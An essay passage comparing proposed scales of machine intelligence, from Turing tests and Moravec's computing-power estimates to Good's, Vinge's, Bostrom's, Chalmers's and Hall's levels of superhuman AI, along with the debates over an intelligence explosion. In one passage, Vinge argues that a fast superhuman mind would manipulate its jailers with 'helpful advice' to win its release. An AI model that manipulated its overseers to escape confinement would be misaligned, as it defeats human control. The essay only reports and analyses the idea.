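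They had said in advance that the model would pass if the judges did not do significantly better than chance, and by this standard it passed. But this standard is easier to meet in a small study, where even a real difference may not reach significance. With 36 games, the margin of error is wide enough that the result is also compatible with judges who are right nearly two-thirds of the time.

The judges' reasons are probably more informative than the score. Sixteen judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in 23 intermediate judgements. Of these, 2 were correct and 15 were wrong, because the colloquial answer usually came from the model. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends partly on what people believe AI can do. However, *Inverse Turing Bench* reports that an exit survey in the earlier English-language study found no consistent link between accuracy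 and how much participants said they knew about language models. People may not know whether their ideas about AI are out of date.

Machines have done worse in some other formats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a spoken version of the test, listeners judged human speakers to be human 86.7% of the time in English, and judged no system to be human more than 37.8% of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers correctly picked out real group discussions from language models' imitations 61% of the time. Very short discussions were harder to tell apart, which is a reason to be careful with results from five-minute games.

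All of these tests fall far short of T2. The longest Finnish game lasted 100 minutes, while Harnad asked for a lifetime of letters to many people. His scale has no level between t1 and T2, so GPT-4.5 stays at t1 with the chess programs, although it can discuss almost anything. Harnad also held that a machine whose engineers don't know how it works may be useful AI but can't explain human thinking, and nobody yet fully understands how large language models produce their answers. Turing, by contrast, explicitly allowed machines whose makers could not describe how they worked.

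Some scholars hold that no reported test has met even Turing's own terms. This is difficult to judge because he set so few, and did not specify how long the game should last or how many rounds it should have. Results also vary with the design of the test. Segersven and Henttonen note that a 2025 experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, *The Imitation Game According to Turing*, had a different result from Jones and Bergen's.

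Modern tests depart most clearly from Turing's in what they compare the machine's success with. Turing asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often with the machine as they are when a man pretends to be a woman. Jones and Bergen, like Segersven and Henttonen, compared the machine's success with chance. If interrogators in the original party game were right 60% of the time, for example, a machine they correctly identified 60% of the time would meet Turing's standard but fail the modern one.

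## Levels by computing power and animal brains

Harnad ranked the robots of 2000 below molluscs, while Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) put the best of them level with a guppy. Moravec mostly judged a robot by the speed of its computer, rather than by how much of a person's behaviour it could reproduce. He matched each computer to the animal whose nervous system he thought did the same amount of work. He measured speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is a very small step, such as adding two ten-digit numbers.

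### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec based his conversion between nerve tissue and computer instructions on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood the retina unusually well, and robot builders had written programs that did part of the same job.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries about ten signals a second about edges or movements in its own small patch of the image, or 10 million signals a second in all. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer needs a billion instructions a second (1,000 MIPS) to match the retina. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain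 does as much work for its size, a computer needs about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, to match it.

The first half of this calculation is fairly solid, because engineers can run the vision program and count the instructions. The second half is much less certain, and Moravec called it a risky extrapolation. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) how his figure had grown. In the early 1970s he compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 1 trillion operations a second. In the 1980s he started from the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion.

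Moravec used the same figure for the retina's computing power in his last two estimates, so the tenfold rise came from how he scaled it up to the whole brain. His 1998 paper gives 100 million neurons for the retina and 100 billion for the brain. Scaling by neuron count would have given only 1 million MIPS.

Moravec checked his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the human brain against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second when it beat Kasparov. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS while it played chess, although its general-purpose power was only about 1,000 MIPS. Three million MIPS is about one thirtieth of the brain estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to the strange problems of chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. He concluded that the near-equal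 match supported his estimate.

This is weak support, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the true figure for the brain were a tenth of the estimate, his efficiency would be about a third, and if it were ten times the estimate, about one three-hundredth. Either seems about as plausible as one thirtieth. The computing power that championship chess requires also depends on the program. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik while examining about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate.

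### From bacteria to guppies

Moravec also placed earlier robots on his scale. Some of the descriptions below come from slides for his undated talk *Robots*, which he seems to have given in the early 2000s.

| Date | Robot | Hardware | What it did | Moravec's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1950 | "Tortoises" built by the brain-wave researcher William Grey Walter | Two vacuum-tube amplifiers | Moved around a lighted hutch until the battery ran low, then went in to recharge | Bacteria |
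| Early 1960s | The Johns Hopkins "Beast" | Several dozen transistors | Kept to the middle of corridors by sonar, found wall sockets and plugged itself in | A *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism |
| About 1970 | Stanford Cart and SRI's Shakey | Computers of about 0.25 MIPS, linked by radio | The Cart followed white lines, and Shakey found large blocks and reasoned about them | The first animals with nervous systems |
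| 1980 | Stanford Cart, with a better program | 1 MIPS | Took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles | A slug |
| Early 1990s | Various research robots | 10 MIPS | Mapped corridors in two dimensions as they moved | The tiniest fish or a medium insect |
| 2000 | Robots with several cameras | 1,000 MIPS | Built detailed three-dimensional maps | A guppy |

The tortoises and the Beast had no computers, so Moravec must have matched them by their behaviour. He also judged the 1980 Cart by its behaviour, writing that its performance was sluglike in complexity and speed. The lower part of the scale therefore uses both behaviour and computing power. The two criteria agree reasonably well there, which is some evidence for the scale, although Moravec made all the comparisons himself.

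### Four generations and four kinds of learning

Moravec expected robots to be useful long before they reached 100 million MIPS. He predicted four generations of "universal robots", machines that could run programs for many different physical jobs. The speeds in the table are from his 1999 and 2000 articles. The last two columns give his dates from 1991 and from the later talk.

| Generation | Speed in MIPS | Animal | Kind of learning | Dates given in 1991 | Dates in the later talk |
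|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | Lizard | None: fixed programs | 2000–2010 | 2020 |
| Second | 100,000 | Mouse | Reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | Around 2030 |
| Third | 5 million | Monkey | Rehearsal in simulation | 2020–2030 | Later decades |
| Fourth | 100 million | Human | Reasoning about its model of the world | 2030–2040 | By mid-century |

In 1991 Moravec illustrated the differences between robot generations with a robot that makes beef Stroganoff. A first-generation robot follows a fixed list of steps. If it bangs its elbow while chopping the beef, it will do so again next time unless its owner finds it another place to work or gets a fix from the software company.

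A second-generation robot has several ways to do each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. Each way has a numerical weight that indicates how desirable it is. Collisions lower the weights of the actions the robot has just taken, and good results, such as finishing a job efficiently, raise them. If the robot keeps bumping into things while chopping with one hand, it eventually switches to the other.

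Moravec's third-generation robot rehearses cooking in a simulation of the kitchen. When its elbow hits a cabinet in the simulation, its weights change as if the collision were real, so it learns to avoid the cabinet before it starts to cook. Moravec expected that building the simulators would take thousands of programmers, as well as robots to gather experience, because the simulators would have to include how objects behave and what people want. If you asked such a robot why there were candles on the table, it could consult its simulation and answer that it put them there because its owner likes candlelit dinners.

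The fourth generation adds a reasoning program that works on the simulation. Reasoning programs had existed for decades, but they had no model of the world behind their symbols, so a medical program, in Moravec's example, might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

The kinds of learning are probably the most useful part of this scale, because they describe what a robot can do when something unexpected happens. They are only loosely connected to the speeds, because Moravec derived the speeds from the sizes of animal brains and did not calculate how much computing each kind of learning needs. One of his examples suggests that some learning needs very little. By 1958 Arthur Samuel had a draughts program that adjusted its own way of scoring positions on a computer that did less than 1 MIPS, and it later beat a strong human player. Playing draughts is far simpler than working in a kitchen,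 so the speed required must depend on the task as well as the kind of learning.

### How the lizard stage moved from 2010 to 2020

In 1991 Moravec estimated that the first generation would need about 1,000 MIPS. His 1999 *Rise of the Robots* gave 5,000 MIPS and predicted lizard-like robots by 2010. The later talk put a household vacuum cleaner in 2010, robots with the skills of a frog in 2015, and the lizard stage, at tens of thousands of MIPS, in 2020.

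*Rise of the Robots*, an updated version of the article published in Scientific American in 2008, again gave the date as 2010, now with 20,000 MIPS. Moravec probably updated the speeds and left the old date in place. He had also raised his estimate for the guppy's brain from 1,000 MIPS to 10,000, while the mouse stayed at 100,000.

Computers reached the speeds Moravec had predicted on schedule. In 2008 an ordinary desktop computer did more than 10,000 MIPS, twice his 1999 estimate for a lizard. Seegrid, a company he helped found, had sold its first dozen robots by late 2007. They had about 5,000 MIPS and pulled loads through warehouses along routes that a person had shown them once. Doing this without wires in the floor was a real achievement, but the robots were far from being able to do nearly every simple chore. They had the computing speed he once gave for a lizard, but not a lizard's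 range of skills.

Reliability was one of the main obstacles. Moravec reported that customers rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner, rolled over somebody's foot or fell down the stairs. Customers wanted at least six months without trouble, a requirement that a scale based on speed does not measure.

### Objections to the 1998 paper

Moravec based his forecasts on the claim that AI has improved about as fast as researchers' computers. He thought the field made little progress from 1960 to 1990 because its computers stayed at about 1 MIPS. Computing became much cheaper in that period, but AI laboratories bought cheaper machines and more of them, so the computing power available to each program hardly changed. After 1990 that power doubled every year, and robots soon drove themselves across the United States.

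In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer determines the pace of AI progress. He argued that if the typical researcher's computer does, funders could speed up AI by dismissing nearly all researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If the fastest computer available to any AI researcher does, Moravec needed to show that no AI researcher had a fast one before 1990.

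Moravec replied that AI never had the money for supercomputers, most of which went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers. A few AI laboratories got a Connection Machine, a computer made of thousands of small processors. Moravec tried one in 1992 and got at most about 40 MIPS from it, while the workstation on his desk ran at 20.

He also worked out an example of Hanson's proposal. A thousand researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with a $10-million supercomputer each would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. This abandons much of the original claim, since progress would then depend on the number of people experimenting as well as the speed of their computers. Hanson pointed out that the example also left out how many trials would be needed.

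Hanson's second objection was that Moravec's evidence came from chess, vision, speech and handwriting. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought progress there was limited by computer speed. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, where faster computers might not help much. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring that knowledge was then an exception to the claim about speed. Moravec conceded only that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, such as when a few researchers are suddenly given immense computing power.

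Anders Sandberg, who studied computer models of the brain, criticized Moravec's estimate. The retina is thin, flat and highly specialized, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that may do much more computation for its size. He offered another estimate based on groups of about 100 neurons in the cortex. With about 100 million groups, each connected to 1% of the others and sending 100 signals a second, the brain would handle 10,000 trillion signals a second. If each signal takes one instruction to process, that is 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

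Moravec thought that his estimate from the retina could be too high, because evolution may have perfected the retina more than other tissue given the importance of sight, or too low, because the need to be transparent may have held it back. He rejected counts of signals on the grounds that only the final result of a computation matters, although his own estimate of the early 1970s had relied on a similar count. Depending on the method, the human level falls between 1 million and 10 billion MIPS, a difference of about 13 years if computing power doubles yearly, as Moravec assumed.

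In the same discussion, Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, argued that speed is only one necessary condition and that the machine's structure also matters. A project to build "fifth-generation" computers had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but it achieved little. Moravec asked in return whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than ours, and the computers used in AI had been much further behind. This is a good reason to think that a machine needs enough computing power, but it doesn't show that enough computing power would produce the right program.

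### Freitas's sentience quotient

In *Xenopsychology* (1984), an article about alien minds for a science-fiction magazine, Robert Freitas proposed rating brains by a "sentience quotient" (SQ). It is the base-10 logarithm of the number of bits a brain processes per second per kilogram of its mass.

A human neuron has a mass of about 10⁻¹⁰ kilograms and, on Freitas's figures, processes 1,000 to 3,000 bits a second. Dividing 1,000 by 10⁻¹⁰ gives 10¹³, so humans have an SQ of +13. Freitas put the Cray I supercomputer at about +9, the Apple II home computer at +5 and the Venus flytrap at about +1. He calculated that the scale runs from −70, for a single neuron that has the mass of the universe and has processed one bit since time began, to a limit of +50 set by quantum physics.

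The SQ measures efficiency, so it does not account for brain size. Freitas noted that insects and mammals all fall within a few points of the human value, and that honeybees and humans have roughly equal SQs. Moravec's scale places the same animals far apart because it measures the total computing power of the brain, which makes it a better guide to what an animal can do. Freitas called the SQ a measure of potential and acknowledged that a very small or badly programmed brain with a high SQ could still be very stupid.

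### Moravec's scale in 2026

Moravec predicted in 1998 that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS (100 trillion instructions a second) before 2030, and on paper they have. By Nvidia's specification, the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for about $2,000, does roughly 100 trillion calculations a second on 32-bit numbers. The H100, a chip for AI data centres that Nvidia introduced in 2022, does about 67 trillion, or nearly 1,000 trillion on the less precise 16-bit numbers common in AI.

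These figures are not really in MIPS, because an instruction can be any step of an ordinary program, including a decision about what to do next, while graphics chips reach their top speed only on huge batches of similar multiplications and additions. Deep Blue likewise reached 3 million MIPS at chess but only 1,000 in general use. The comparison is reasonable for this purpose because AI programs consist largely of batches of similar multiplications and additions. The forecast of computing power has held up well. It relied on the same falling costs that J. Storrs Hall later used.

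Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested in the 1998 commentary that specialized chips could bring the date forward. Moravec thought their advantage might not last, but large AI systems now run almost entirely on graphics chips and other specialized processors.

Moravec's forecast of robots has done much worse. Shops sell small vacuum cleaners that map a home, recharge themselves and empty their own dust, much as he imagined for 2010. Warehouses use self-guided vehicles, and driverless taxis carry passengers in some cities. But these machines are narrow AI, and the lizard stage requires one robot that can run a program for almost any simple chore. Companies have shown humanoid robots that fold laundry and move boxes, but it seems that none yet does most household chores reliably without human help. If so, robots have not clearly reached the first of Moravec's four generations.

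The kinds of learning he described have also come in a different order. Engineers now commonly train walking robots by reward and punishment in simulation, which combines the second and third kinds. A robot trained this way can learn to walk over rubble and still be unable to clear a table.

Moravec wrote in 1999 that his assumption would be wrong if robots with enough computing power to match the whole brain still lacked some animal or human skill. Tidying a kitchen may look like such a skill, but he gave no time limit, so a defender can say that the software will follow. A defender can also point to higher estimates of the brain's computing power, although even Sandberg's figure comes to only about ten H100s. The record does count against the stronger claim that computing power determines the pace of progress, because the power for a lizard has been cheap for well over a decade.

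The worm *C. elegans* presents a related problem for any ranking by brain size. In 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers knew all 302 of its neurons and how they connect, but still could not simulate much of its behaviour. At Moravec's rate of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, matching the worm's nervous system would take about 0.3 MIPS, which AI laboratories had around 1970. Moravec could fairly object that his rate was for programs that imitate what large groups of neurons achieve, and would not be enough to simulate single ones. Even so, the example shows that plenty of computing power and a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to explain how a nervous system works.

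### Why machines could reason in text before they could do the chores

Moravec expected reasoning to come last in robots, although it had come first in computers. By the early 1970s, reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very good at it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so we are not very good at it in absolute terms, and a machine needs less computing power to compete with us.

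He illustrated this in 1998 with a landscape that a flood is slowly covering. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Language models don't fit this picture well, so evolution can't be the whole explanation. They can pass for people in a short typed conversation, which is at least part of social interaction, while robots still struggle with movement and hand-eye coordination.

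A better explanation may lie in Moravec's replies to Hanson. He observed that computers constantly interact with people, so they can rely on human intelligence for the hard parts of a problem, such as getting data from the physical world, whereas a robot has to do those parts itself. Text is an extreme case, because its writers had already looked at the world, picked out what mattered and put it into words. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other reasons, but nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel as they reach around a cupboard. Robot builders have to collect much of that data themselves, as Moravec expected when he imagined sending robots out to gather experience.

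From the start, convenience influenced which problems researchers chose. Brooks recalled that in the early 1960s researchers who wanted to give a computer a picture had to print a photograph, fix it to a rotating drum and scan it with a light sensor. Many worked on games, algebra and logic instead, where a keyboard and a printer were enough.

Mistakes also do less harm in text. A user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can ask again, but a robot that drops a pan of hot oil can't undo the spill. Many people will put up with a chatbot that is wrong several times a day, while Moravec's customers wanted robots that could go six months without a serious mistake.

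## Levels placed around and above human ability

Moravec's scale ended at its fourth generation, the human level. Other writers measured machines against the range of human ability and were mostly interested in levels above it. They could define their levels without estimating the brain's computing power, but they had to specify which human they meant and how far above that human a machine must be.

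### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. This is a high threshold, since a machine that outdid everyone at mathematics but was merely good at writing novels would not qualify. Good begins the paper by asserting that the survival of humanity depends on building such a machine early.

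Good needed this breadth for his argument because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person. Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that if people built the first such machine, and it can design a better machine than any person can, then it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

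Good's definition does not fully support his argument. He compared the machine with any one person, but teams design machines, building on the work of many earlier teams. A machine could be cleverer than each engineer in a company and still be unable to improve on what they achieved together. The argument is stronger if the machine can outdo the whole group that built it, which is a higher threshold than the one Good set.

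Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes this condition but thinks it could not be met, because such a machine would be no more our tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Chalmers ends his quotation of Good just before the condition, as does Yudkowsky (2013) in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

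Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did.

### Vinge's fast dog

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. He expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event "the Singularity" because he thought existing models of the future would be useless beyond it.

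He did not limit superhuman intelligence to computer programs. Large networks and their users might together "wake up" as a superhuman mind, people might become superhuman through very close links with computers, and biologists might improve the human brain. He remarked that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. This is a problem for any scale that measures machines against people, since the human standard rises when people have better tools.

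Vinge divided superhuman minds into two levels. He called the lower level, a mind that is only faster than ours, "weakly superhuman", and introduced it while arguing that nobody could safely keep such a mind locked up. He compared it to a person confined at home, with only limited contact with jailers who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's own time, each about half a minute for the jailers, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that would happen to lead to the prisoner's release. He thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at that speed is tens of thousands of years.

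"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-equivalent mind run at high speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life. He clearly thought it would not, although it might if someone had cleverly rewired it first. He found it hard to say precisely what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, but suggested that it could communicate far faster than speech and writing allow and might copy and merge parts of itself. These guesses about how such a mind would be built do not provide a test for whether a machine has reached the level.

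The dog example makes it plausible that speed alone is not always enough, but the same limit might not apply to people if they differ from dogs in some way that removes it. Hanson argued that people do differ in such a way in *comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of responses that he, the philosopher Max More, Yudkowsky and others published in 1998. He pointed out that theories of language and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. People are general in this sense and goldfish are not, so a goldfish's inability to understand us is poor evidence that we could not understand a superhuman mind. Another contributor thought that superhuman minds might differ from ours as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

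This reply is more convincing about what people could understand in principle than about what they could do. A person with unlimited time and paper could follow any proof a machine found, one step at a time, but might never have found it. In practice, no one would live long enough to finish a sufficiently long proof.

### Bostrom's superintelligence and its three forms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. This is close to Good's definition, with two changes. Bostrom requires superiority in "practically every field" rather than "all", so one weakness would not disqualify a machine. He also includes social skills and wisdom, which makes it harder for a machine that is mainly good at engineering to qualify.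 The definition leaves open what the intellect is made of and whether it is conscious.

Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not consider them intellects, and they do much worse than one human brain in many fields, such as real-time conversation. If they counted, superintelligence would have existed for centuries.

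In August 1998 Bostrom posted a *FAQ* on the subject to a mailing list, drawing a distinction much like Vinge's between weak and strong superintelligence. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain running faster, such as a copy of a person's brain on a computer. If it ran a thousand times faster than a biological brain, it would see the world slowed down by the same factor. Strong superintelligence would also be better in quality. Bostrom again used the example of a dog, whose brain would not become equivalent to a human's however much it was sped up. He was more cautious than Vinge, saying only that some people think there could be a similar difference in quality above the human level, and that the distinction between weak and strong may not be clear-cut.

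Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, defines them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best at tasks they can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. Bostrom thought each form could eventually produce the others, so although they differ in what they can do directly, they may not differ in what they can bring about in the end.

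The summary also illustrates how speed differs from numbers with the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast will find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people will find it only a little sooner than one would. On this view, a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, but the group can't do everything the fast mind can. Groups may have some advantage because their members know different things and approach problems differently, although one fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

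The concept of collective superintelligence seems to loosen Bostrom's 1998 rule, which excludes a community of any size because a community is not an intellect. In *Collective superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry based on the book, Leo and Pablo write that the group must vastly outstrip any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Today's scientific community presumably fails this condition because it is itself a current system, but a much larger or better organized one could pass.

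### Chalmers's AI, AI+ and AI++

Chalmers specified his points of comparison more exactly than Good, Vinge or Bostrom did. He defined "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", which he also called superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

| Level | Compared with | How far above |
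|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | The cleverest human, in every intellectual activity | "Far" |
| Weak superhumanity (1993) | A human mind | Faster only |
| Strong superhumanity (1993) | A human mind | Different in kind, by an unstated amount |
| Superintelligence (1998) | The best human brains, in practically every field | "Much" |
| AI (2010) | An average human | Equal or better |
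| AI+ (2010) | The most intelligent human | Any amount |
| AI++ (2010) | The most intelligent human | At least the gap between that person and a mouse |

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET, a technology think tank, complained that Chalmers had refused to define any of the three terms in a talk on the same argument. The published paper defines them, but the definitions depend on a single measure of intelligence that gives every system a value, and Chalmers admitted that people might doubt such a measure exists.

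Chalmers's definition of AI++ as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse requires a measure with meaningful distances. Suppose the mouse scores 1 and the human scores 100. If "as far beyond" means the same difference, AI++ begins at 199. If it means the same ratio, AI++ begins at 10,000. Chalmers noticed a related problem with his argument, which is that almost any measure on which intelligence explodes can be rescaled, for example by taking logarithms, into one on which it does not. He therefore asked only for measures that fit our intuitions reasonably well, and suggested defining AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

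Chalmers assumed that speed and intelligence are independent, so a system that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. Vinge's weakly superhuman mind, if it started as an average person, would therefore stay at Chalmers's "AI" level even at a million times human speed. This seems odd for a scale of what machines can do, because a machine that did a year's research every half minute would change the world more than one slightly cleverer than Einstein working at his pace.

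Chalmers used current human standards as the baseline and counted people with electronic brain implants as artificial systems. The threshold for AI+ will therefore stay where it was in 2010, even if implants make people much more intelligent. He set aside Searle's doubts about machine minds by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour, arguing that a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

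### The 1998 dispute over the step from human to superhuman

The scales place human-level and superhuman machines on neighbouring levels but don't indicate how long it takes to get from one to the other. Vinge had little doubt that once people could build a machine equivalent to a human, more intelligent ones would follow shortly after. Max More had no doubt about human-level AI but doubted this next step. He reported that most people who heard Vinge's idea instead doubted that human-level AI was possible and accepted the rest.

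More granted that weak superhumanity would probably come easily, through faster computers. But he argued that a very fast human-level mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Its imagination and its ability to follow long chains of reasoning would still be limited, and it would need the cooperation of slower people. More also pointed out that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to raise it, and he saw no reason why machines at the same level should do better. One AI might think much faster than one scientist, but scientists can divide the work among themselves. He thought large improvements could take years, decades or even centuries, and he expected the wider economy to absorb them gradually, in "a Surge, not a Singularity".

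His comparison with cognitive scientists leaves out the important difference that scientists cannot edit the connections in their own brains, whereas a program can in principle read and change its own code. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, emphasized this difference. He called More's objection the best anyone had raised, and replied that "human-equivalent" AI would not be equivalent to a human, because a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy at routine work, and the human and computer abilities would reinforce each other.

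Yudkowsky later set out stages for a "seed AI", a system built to improve its own design repeatedly. He expected it to get stuck until it understood its own architecture well enough to redesign it. It would then improve in a sharp "snap" that began below human level and stopped well above it.

Yudkowsky attributed the snap to the computing power that an inefficient early system would need. The first crude seed AI might have a hundred times the power of a human brain and waste nearly all of it. If it then learned to use its hardware as efficiently as the brain does, its old abilities would take up only 1% of that power, leaving 99% for growth. But if efficient programming let it reach human-equivalent ability on a tenth of a brain's power, it would have nothing to spare and could stay at the human level for years. He thought ten years was the upper limit. He also conceded that people all have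 roughly similar intelligence, which might be a sign of a bottleneck that machines would meet too.

Neither man had measurements of a self-improving system, so each guessed how quickly improvements become harder to find. Hanson centred his criticism on this question. He thought some people pictured an engineer who keeps making itself 1% smarter, and so gets better at the task, while the task stays equally hard. On these assumptions, its intelligence would become infinite in a finite time. In practice, people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and further years of schooling add less and less. Average IQ scores rose steadily over the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip engineers far more productive for decades, but their design problems also grew harder, and progress in chips did not speed up.

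Chalmers later stated the point at issue as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% increase yields only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a limit of about 21% above the starting point. A sequence that started from the most intelligent human would reach AI+ but never get near AI++.

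Chalmers argued in three steps that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. For the second step, he argued that the method that first produces AI will probably be one that people can extend. Biological reproduction also produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not make children more intelligent. Simulating a human brain has the same limit, since beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent. A learning algorithm is different because its designers can improve it or run it for longer. This is a fairly good argument that AI+ would follow AI, and Chalmers allowed decades for that step. The third step relies on the proportionality thesis, which is much less certain.

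Chalmers also showed that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only one ability, perhaps programming, that helps a system create systems with more of that ability. Other abilities would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with it, so a machine might become vastly better at science without becoming any wiser. This weakens the case for a single scale of levels, because the explosion might raise each ability to a different level.

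In his 2013 paper Yudkowsky compared the possibilities to a nuclear reactor, though he warned that he did not mean the comparison as an argument. In a reactor the key number is how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Below one, the reaction dies out. In Chicago in 1942 it was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. In a bomb it may be about 2.3. The corresponding question for AI is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky named three cases:

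- In an "intelligence fizzle", each gain requires exponentially more work and progress soon stalls.
- In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up economic growth, and no single system contributes more than a tiny part. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- In an "intelligence explosion", one system improves quickly because it can change its own software and acquire more hardware without waiting for anyone to build new factories.

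### Hall's six kinds

J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* (2007) has the most finely divided of these scales, with six kinds of AI named by Greek prefixes: hypohuman, diahuman, parahuman, allohuman, epihuman and hyperhuman. Only four of these names describe a level of ability.

Hall called AI below the human level "hypohuman", from the prefix meaning "under", and put most existing AI there, in spite of Deep Blue. He also used the prefix to mean under someone's authority, as with the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, most of which are less clever than people and also have to obey them. Good's docile ultraintelligent machine would be hypohuman only in the second sense, because it would obey people but be far cleverer than any of them.

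Hall used "diahuman", from "dia" meaning through or across (as in "diameter"), for the period in which the abilities of AI are crossing the human range. The term refers to a phase in the field's development, and applies only by extension to a single program that belongs to that phase. He rejected the more obvious term, "human-equivalent", as misleading. In 2007 machines were already beyond the human scale at chess but had not yet reached it at reading and writing. Calling them equivalent to a human would require deciding which abilities matter most, which he thought was hard.

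Later events have supported him. Machines have learned to read and write, but robots still struggle to clear a table, so abilities continue to cross the human range at very different times. Chalmers's "AI" gives us no way to describe this, because comparing a machine with an average person would require combining its superhuman chess and poor housekeeping into one value.

The drawback of a phase is that it has no sharp beginning or end. If it begins when the first ability passes the human range, it began with arithmetic in the 1940s at the latest. Hall thought that AI was entering its early part in 2007, because some people also learn poorly and are competent only at simple jobs they have been trained to do. He expected the core of the phase to be machines that learn for themselves. Towards its end, they would also decide what they needed to learn, as the brightest people do. His threshold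 here is therefore independence in learning, not skill at any particular task.

#### Parahuman and allohuman AI

"Para" means alongside, as in Hall's examples, the paralegal and the paramedic. Parahuman AI resembles people closely enough to work beside them, understand them and communicate with them easily. Allohuman AI, from "allo", meaning other, may be as intelligent as people but differ from them in its senses, its built-in ways of representing the world or its motives.

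People have an instinctive feel for how objects fall and what other people want. An allohuman machine might learn both subjects from scratch, as we learn physics at school. Hall thought this would matter less than one might expect, because people can become extremely fluent at skills evolution did not prepare them for. Reading is learned, and practised readers take in text faster than anyone can speak it. He also mentioned accountants who use a calculator so fluently that the numbers seem to run through their fingers.

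Parahuman and allohuman AI differ in style rather than level, so a machine of either style could in principle be less or more intelligent than a person. Harnad's scale ranks machines only by their likeness to people, so a highly intelligent allohuman machine that could not pass for a person would rank low on it. Turing had conceded that an intelligent machine could fail his imitation game for a similar reason.

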